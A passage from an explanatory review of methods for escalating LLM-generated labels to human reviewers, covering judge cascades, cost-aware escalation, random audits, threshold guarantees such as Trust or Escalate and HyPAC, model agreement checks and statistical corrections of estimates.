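| pplx-decider 1.2, LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Jev 1.14, JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2, JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

The two LLMBar cascades cost 15% and 21% as much as using Opus for everything. On JudgeBench, cascading required far more escalation and still fell short of Opus. A weaker first judge, Kev-4B, had to escalate 80% of the LLMBar questions to come within one point of Opus, which leaves little room for savings.

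The thresholds didn't always carry over, even to new questions from the same test. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four answers, Jev's threshold escalated nothing. Kev-4B escalated 16% and ended up 17 points less accurate than Opus, because the 78 questions used to set its threshold happened to be easier than the rest. Subramanian concludes that a team still needs a few hundred labelled items from its own data to set the threshold. These tests also involve judging AI answers, so the share escalated may be quite different when a model applies a codebook.

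Some items need a person because no available model can label them correctly. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) sends e-commerce items to a fast model, a reasoning model or a human annotator. It escalated 305 of 1,405 test items to people, and both models failed on about half of those. The fast model was right on 39.7% of the escalated items and the reasoning model on 33.8%. Even a perfect choice between the two models for every test item would have reached only 79.1% accuracy.

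Human review is much easier to justify on items like these. A reviewer who was right 70% of the time would lower the fast model's error rate by 30 percentage points, so review would be worthwhile if a wrong label cost more than about 3.3 times as much as a review. In the running example, with an equally accurate reviewer, the threshold was 20 times the cost of a review.

If the labels are only needed to train a classifier, the money may be better spent on a larger number of uncorrected LLM labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), classifiers for detecting hate speech on TikTok performed better when trained on 25,000 LLM labels, which cost $29, than on $316 of human labels for three of the four base models tested.

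However, 11% to 39% of the errors made by the classifiers trained on LLM labels had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. If a team later used such a classifier in an escalation pipeline, reviewing low-confidence items would therefore catch fewer of the classifier's errors.

### Telling the model the costs and letting it decide

A team could tell the LLM what reviews and errors cost and ask it to decide which items to escalate, instead of setting a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on hotel cancellations, loan approvals, film preferences and toxic comments on Wikipedia. The models first made a yes-or-no prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The prompt usually included an accuracy figure (for example, that 91% of applicants with a high credit score received a loan) to separate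 the escalation decision from the models' own confidence.

When the models were given no information about costs, their escalation thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases, was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. By the break-even rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about as much as two reviews, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about as much as 11. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so switching models could greatly change the number of reviews, even with the same prompt.

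DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the penalty for escalating. With those penalties, the best policy is to escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. The table shows the share of cases in which each model followed that rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
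| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason before deciding. Even the best combination got about one decision in eight wrong, although the prompt contained every number needed for the calculation. The runs with extended reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less certain.

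Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost perfect decisions, including on the film task, which wasn't in its training data.

But it had learned to do the calculation, not to recognize its own errors. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Across all cost ratios, its decisions were still right about 84% of the time, because very high or low ratios lead to the same decision for a wide range of accuracies. At a ratio of four, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time. A labelling pipeline can do the cost calculation in a line of code, so this kind of training adds little unless the team already has a reliable estimate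 of p.

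## Which designs limit the errors that escalation lets through?

The simplest safeguard is a random audit of the LLM labels that aren't escalated, which shows how common missed errors are but doesn't prevent them. A team can also set the escalation threshold using a sample of human labels, replace the model's stated confidence with a better signal, or correct its published estimates instead of the individual labels.

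### Auditing the kept labels

Reviewing only low-confidence items cannot show how many errors a pipeline misses. In the running example, perfect reviewers would find the same 70 errors whether the 800 kept comments contained 0, 80 or 300 errors.

An audit needs a random sample of the kept labels. If their true error rate is e, the chance that n audited labels are all correct is about (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, 300 audited labels would all be correct only about 5% of the time. A team that finds no errors in 300 labels can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit of n labels finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

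| Errors found | Upper bound, 60 audited | Upper bound, 100 audited | Upper bound, 300 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

These bounds hardly depend on how many labels the pipeline keeps, so audits suit large datasets best. Checking 300 of 100,000 kept labels adds little to the cost per label. Checking 300 of the 800 in the running example would cost $300, twice what escalation saves with perfect reviewers. Checking only 100 would find about ten errors, which would put the error rate between 5% and 18%. That range is wide, but a team that had expected 2% would learn that its estimate was too low.

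Auditors shouldn't see the model's label. If seeing it made them accept half of the wrong labels, finding no errors in 300 audited comments would only show that the error rate was below about 2%. A rare label also needs its own sample. If the model labelled only 20 of the 800 kept comments "hostile", a random audit of 100 would include two or three.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A team can also use a sample of human labels to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted labels below a limit. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a safety margin, because the sample may contain unusually few errors, and the lowest threshold that meets the limit in the sample may then be too low for other cases. The paper develops the method for LLMs that judge which of two AI-written texts is better, but a team can use it for other labels too.

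The team first picks a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 10% for each. It has people label a random sample, then tests thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the LLM labels it would keep and calculates the highest true error rate that would have a 10% chance of producing so few. It lowers the threshold until this upper bound exceeds the maximum, then uses the last threshold that passed.

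The table applies the method to a sample of 500 comments with the same mix of scores and errors as the running example.

| Scores kept | Labels kept | Errors | Error rate in sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 250 | 16 | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| 0.90 or higher | 350 | 29 | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 0.85 or higher | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.75 or higher | 460 | 58 | 12.6% | 14.8% |

The team would keep the LLM's labels only for comments with a score of 0.95, half of the total. Without the safety margin, it would have kept the labels for all comments scored 0.85 or higher and saved much more work, but with no protection against a sample that happened to contain unusually few errors. A larger sample would bring the upper bounds closer to the observed rates and let the team keep more labels.

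The method guarantees that a kept label for a new item agrees with the human majority with a probability of at least 90%, and this holds for at least 90% of the samples the team could have drawn. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method measures the error rate at each threshold directly. But if the scores rank errors badly, the team can keep few labels. The guarantee is an average over all kept items, so the error rate could be much higher for one kind of comment.

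Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts (TL;DR) and on chatbot answers (ChatArena). Each item went first to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5-turbo if Mistral's confidence was too low, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo's was too. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low, the item got no label, and in a labelling pipeline it would go to a person. The table shows the share of items that got a label and how many of 1,000 random splits of the data met the target of 90% agreement on TL;DR and 85% on ChatArena.

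| How the threshold was chosen | TL;DR: coverage | TL;DR: target met | ChatArena: coverage | ChatArena: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence equal to the target, GPT-4-turbo | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest threshold that met the target in the sample, GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper bound, three models | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The first row gives the results of taking confidence scores at face value. A sample of 500 human labels isn't enough by itself, since the threshold in the second row failed about half the time. With the safety margin, the failure rate fell to the guaranteed 10% and coverage stayed about the same.

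Part of the good coverage came from a different confidence score. Jung and colleagues showed the model five examples of one annotator's choices, repeated this for five annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. But randomly labelled examples alone raised it to 0.705, so most of the gain there came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people. On TL;DR, random labels hardly helped, while real ones raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755.

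### A guarantee for the whole dataset

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the error rate in the finished dataset instead of the error rate among kept labels. If reviewers make no mistakes, the 80 missed errors in the running example give an error rate of 10% among kept labels and 8% in the finished dataset. The same threshold could therefore meet a 10% limit on kept labels and an 8% limit on the dataset.

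HyPAC uses two uncertainty thresholds. A fast model labels the least uncertain items, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. To estimate the error rate for each pair of thresholds, the team draws a sample and gives each item in it a known probability p of being labelled by a person. Each error they find counts as 1/p errors. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right error rate on average.

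For example, with 500 comments, a single threshold of 0.80 and p = 0.5, the pipeline would keep 400 comments, including 40 errors, and people would find about 20 of those errors. The estimated error rate is 20 × 2 / 500 = 8%. HyPAC adds a margin based on the spread of the weighted errors, which gives a 95% upper bound of 10.9%. If people labelled all 500 comments, the bound would be about 10.0%. HyPAC picks the cheapest threshold pair whose upper bound is below the limit.

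Importance sampling is more useful when people are more likely to label the items that the LLM probably got wrong. If p, the probability that a person labels an item, is the same for every item, the method differs little from labelling a smaller random sample. In the experiments, p was 0.9 for every item, so people labelled about 90% of the sample.

Zeng and colleagues aimed for an error rate of at most 5%, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. With small Qwen3 models, HyPAC cut the token total by 78.5% on a set of maths problems and by 49.4% on MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU knowledge test. This total counts each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer a model could give, so the savings depend on that assumption. Adding the reasoning model made little difference on MMLU-Redux, where using only a fast model and people saved 49.0%.

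The evidence that HyPAC meets its guarantee is weaker than the paper implies. Its error rate on MMLU-Redux averaged 4.09% over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the error rate exceeded 5% in about one run in six, although the guarantee allows this in only one run in 20. Random variation among the 2,500 test questions explains little of the difference.

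One likely reason is that the margin in the main experiments is accurate only for large samples. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the error sometimes exceeded the target with this margin. They also tested margins that are valid for any sample size. The simplest of these would raise the upper bound in the example from 10.0% to 13.5%, even with all 500 comments labelled.

HyPAC's proof also seems to have a gap. The search it describes starts with the loosest pair of thresholds and stops at the first success, which gives bad pairs many chances to pass by luck. The search in *Trust or Escalate* starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure.

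### When the guarantees fail

Both guarantees assume that the sample and the remaining items come from the same source. Zeng and colleagues point out that a team can ensure this for a fixed dataset by drawing the sample from it at random. A platform that labels new comments every day can't ensure that future comments will come from the same source as its sample.

Suppose that 20 of the 500 comments with a score of 0.95 insult institutions, like the comment about the council and thieves, and that the model wrongly labels them "hostile". After a local scandal, such comments become three times as common. Errors at that score rise from 32 to 72 and comments from 500 to 540, so the error rate rises from 6.4% to 13.3%. The threshold no longer meets the 10% limit, which can't be seen from the scores but would show up in regular audits of new labels.

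Published tests have covered only mild changes of this kind. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC on brightened photographs from the ImageNet-C benchmark. The error rate stayed below 5%, but the cost saving fell from 41% with the smallest change in brightness to 21% with the largest. The system presumably stayed within the limit because the image classifiers became less confident and sent more photographs to people. A model that mislabels a new kind of comment with high confidence wouldn't send more of those comments to people.

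Doubtful reference labels cause a different problem, because both methods count any difference from a human label as a model error. If the model is wrong on 10% of kept comments and the reference labels are independently wrong on 5%, the two will disagree on 14% of them, and the team would choose a stricter threshold than it needs. But if the annotators saw the model's labels, accepted half of its errors and made no other mistakes, disagreement would be 5%, and the team would approve a threshold with twice the error rate it measured.

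HyPAC also treats every human label as correct. If reviewers are right on only 70% of the 200 escalated comments, as in the earlier comparison with direct annotation, the finished dataset contains 140 errors instead of 80. Its error rate is then 14%, but HyPAC would estimate 8%.

### Agreement between models

A pipeline can avoid confidence scores by escalating items on which two models disagree. Yi did this for French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, whose entries have fields such as the doctor's name, diploma year and address. Two models from different companies transcribed each page. The pipeline accepted fields on which they agreed, and a person settled the rest. A second pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

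On a test page with about 380 fields, the first person handled 70 fields, the second 100 and the final reviewer 16. Single models had word error rates between 0.044 and 0.141. After human review, the rate was 0.030 for one pair and 0.008 for the other, and it was 0.003 after the final review. The final reviewer was also one of the first two people, so the last check wasn't fully independent.

The design relies on models making different mistakes. If two models are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the fields, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share of e₁ × e₂. Yi multiplies 0.087 by 0.044 to get an upper limit of 0.004. But those are error rates per word, and a field with several words is more likely to contain a mistake.

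Comparing two models also exposes errors more easily in transcription than in labelling. Two models that misread a surname will often produce different wrong spellings, but if the only labels are "hostile" and "not hostile", two models that both mislabel a comment always agree. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 comments if both models had an error rate of 15%.

| Errors the models share | Comments escalated | Missed errors | Error rate among kept labels |
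|---|---|---|---|
| About 23 (independent errors) | 255 | about 23 | 3.0% |
| 75 (half of each model's errors) | 150 | 75 | 8.8% |
| 150 (all errors) | 0 | 150 | 15.0% |

If the models' errors were independent, checking for agreement would miss far fewer errors than the confidence score in the running example, which left 80 errors among 800 kept labels. If the models share half of their errors, it misses almost as many as the confidence score did. Escalations also fall as shared errors increase, so a team could think the labels are improving when more errors are being missed.

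Three of the four models made each of the two errors left on Yi's test page. One error was in the surname "Taibout", which is hyphenated across two lines. The models read the hyphen as a "t". The first pair of models agreed on "Taitbout", so nobody checked it. The second pair disagreed, but the person who settled the case also chose "Taitbout". The other error was a missing accent, which was faint on the page and which the final reviewer also overlooked. Using models from different companies doesn't help much when the source is easy to misread, and a vague codebook could cause the same problem.

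Yi then used the method to build a dataset of 13,595 fields. Removing columns with low agreement raised the two pairs' agreement rates from 79.7% and 75.1% of fields to 87.6% and 85.6%. An audit of one accepted field from each of the 60 remaining columns found no errors, but by the earlier calculation, the true error rate could still be almost 5%.

### Confidence from past decisions

Reviewers' earlier decisions can also be used to identify which labels to distrust. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers need to know how many lines of therapy, or distinct courses of treatment, each patient has had. Whenever a patient's drugs changed, GPT-5-mini decided whether a new line had begun.

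The method, called evidence-calibrated selection, groups similar decisions, for example all cases in which doctors repeated the same drugs after a gap. It then estimates the chance that a model decision is wrong from how reviewers have judged others in the group. Applied to comments, the calculation has two steps:

share hostile = (reviewed comments in the group that people labelled hostile + 1) / (reviewed comments in the group + 2)

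chance of error = (times people overturned this model label + 4 × prior) / (times people reviewed this model label + 4)

If the model's label is "hostile", the prior chance of error is 1 minus the hostile share. Suppose reviewers have seen eight insults to institutions and labelled one of them hostile. The share is 2/10 = 0.2, so the prior is 0.8. The model had labelled six of the eight "hostile", and reviewers overturned five of those labels. The chance of error for the next "hostile" label in this group is (5 + 4 × 0.8) / (6 + 4) = 0.82. A "hostile" label on "This council is a pack of thieves" would therefore get a confidence of 0.18 and go to review, even if the model's stated confidence was 0.95.

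Grouping suited the medical task because the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Changes to a different class of drug made up 63% of all decisions but only 5% of the errors. The model's confidence scores did little to help find the errors, since 96% of the scores were 8 or higher out of 10.

Oni and colleagues simulated reviews of 136 patients whose records clinicians had already judged. They counted an error for any patient about whom the model got at least one decision wrong, and measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before the errors among unreviewed patients fell to 5% of all 136.

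| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on past decisions first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (the ideal) | 29.8% |

A real team couldn't stop after reviewing 44.6% of patients, because it wouldn't know that errors had reached 5%. The method's own estimate of the remaining errors fell to 5% after the team had reviewed a median of 56% of patients. With stated confidence, the equivalent was 84%, so the method still saved a lot of work.

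The simulation used 100 samples of 100 patients each, all drawn from the same 136, so it doesn't show how results would vary between hospitals. It also treated the clinicians' decisions as correct. If reviewers repeatedly made the same mistake, the method would assign higher confidence to model labels containing that mistake.

A team labelling comments would also need a way to group them. Grouping by topic, for example, might hide the pattern by mixing insults to institutions with insults to people. In the medical study, every decision started with a confidence of 0.5, so the first reviews went to the patients with the most treatment changes. If each comment had only one label, all the comments would be tied at the start, and the first batch would have to be chosen at random.

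### Correcting the estimate instead of the labels

A researcher can estimate the share of comments that are hostile even if some labels are wrong. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, and the researcher can correct for the rest with a random sample of human labels, but not with escalation alone.

Suppose 250 of the 1,000 comments are truly hostile. The model wrongly labels 100 others "hostile" and misses 50, so its total is 300. Reviewers with perfect accuracy then check the 200 comments with the lowest scores and correct 40 false "hostile" labels and 30 missed ones. The total falls to 290, which gives an estimate of 29% when the true share is 25%. Labelling more comments in the same way wouldn't remove this bias.

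The team could instead draw the 200 comments for review at random from the whole set, with known probabilities. It might randomly select 80 of the 200 low-scoring comments (a probability of 0.40) and 120 of the 800 others (0.15). Each reviewed comment whose human label differs from the model's label then counts as 1 divided by its probability of being reviewed.

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
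| Comments reviewed | 80 of 200 | 120 of 800 |
| False "hostile" labels found | 16 | 9 |
| Missed hostile comments found | 12 | 3 |
| Correction | (12 − 16) / 0.40 = −10 | (3 − 9) / 0.15 = −40 |

The corrected total is 300 − 10 − 40 = 250. The table shows expected numbers, and a real sample would differ by chance. The estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random sample of 200 human labels without the model. Matching that precision without the model would take about 255 human labels, so the model saves only about a fifth of the labelling here, though a more accurate model would save more.

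Three related methods use this kind of correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way to combine many model predictions with a small set of true labels. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed for social science that year, replaces each model label with a corrected value:

corrected value = model label + (1 if reviewed, otherwise 0) / probability of review × (human label − model label)

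If the model wrongly calls a high-scoring comment hostile and a human reviews it, the comment's corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.15 = −5.7. This value is meaningless as a label for one comment, but the average over all comments is right, and researchers can use the corrected values in a regression. The correction matters when errors differ between groups. For example, if the model wrongly labelled comments "hostile" more often under articles about one party, its raw labels would show a false difference between parties.

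In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues proposed confidence-driven inference, which uses the LLM's confidence to set each text's probability of getting a human label. Poor confidence scores make the resulting estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the team knows those probabilities. Zeng and colleagues note that the aim is to draw a valid conclusion from the data, not to label each text accurately.

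The correction works only if every comment has some chance of review. A plain threshold gives kept comments no chance, so no weighting can correct for their errors. A team can solve this by also auditing a random sample of the kept comments. If it reviews all 200 low-scoring comments and a random 100 of the other 800, each difference it finds in the audit counts as eight. The standard error is again about 2.3 points. This takes 300 reviews instead of 200, but the team also corrects the 70 errors among the low-scoring comments.

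### Estimates without a single true label

All these corrections assume that each comment has a true label and that human annotators find it. For ambiguous comments, neither may hold. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose a range for the estimate instead of a single number. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as not hostile, and the upper end counts every one as hostile:

lower end = clear texts labelled hostile / all texts

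upper end = (clear texts labelled hostile + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 comments are ambiguous, as in the earlier example, and 205 of the 850 clear ones are hostile. The share of hostile comments is then between 20.5% and 35.5%. The range is always as wide as the share of ambiguous comments, so collecting more comments doesn't narrow it.

Nakamura and colleagues estimate how many texts are ambiguous without judging every one. They count the texts on which LLMs disagree, then correct that count using a random sample checked by people. For example, if the models disagree on 120 of 1,000 comments, the first estimate is 120. People then check a random 100 of the 1,000 and find five ambiguous comments on which the models agreed and two clear ones on which they disagreed. Each checked comment represents ten, so the corrected estimate is 120 + 10 × (5 − 2) = 150.

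Some evidence suggests that the first guess is reasonable. In a small check with five subject specialists, pairs of them agreed on 93% of the texts where LLMs disagreed least and on 60% of the texts where LLMs disagreed most. The check covered only 40 texts from two studies and compared the extremes of LLM disagreement.

The basic version of the range also assumes that every clear text is labelled correctly. In the running example, the model mislabelled 100 of the 850 clear comments, so the team would need to correct those errors as well. Mistaking a clear text for an ambiguous one only widens the range, but overlooking an ambiguous text can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label can't be ruled out.

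Researchers can still answer some questions with a range of 15 percentage points. If the share of hostile comments were between 20.5% and 35.5% one year and between 38% and 50% the next, hostility would have risen however people read the ambiguous comments. If the two ranges overlapped, labelling more comments wouldn't show whether hostility had risen, but clearer rules for sarcasm might.
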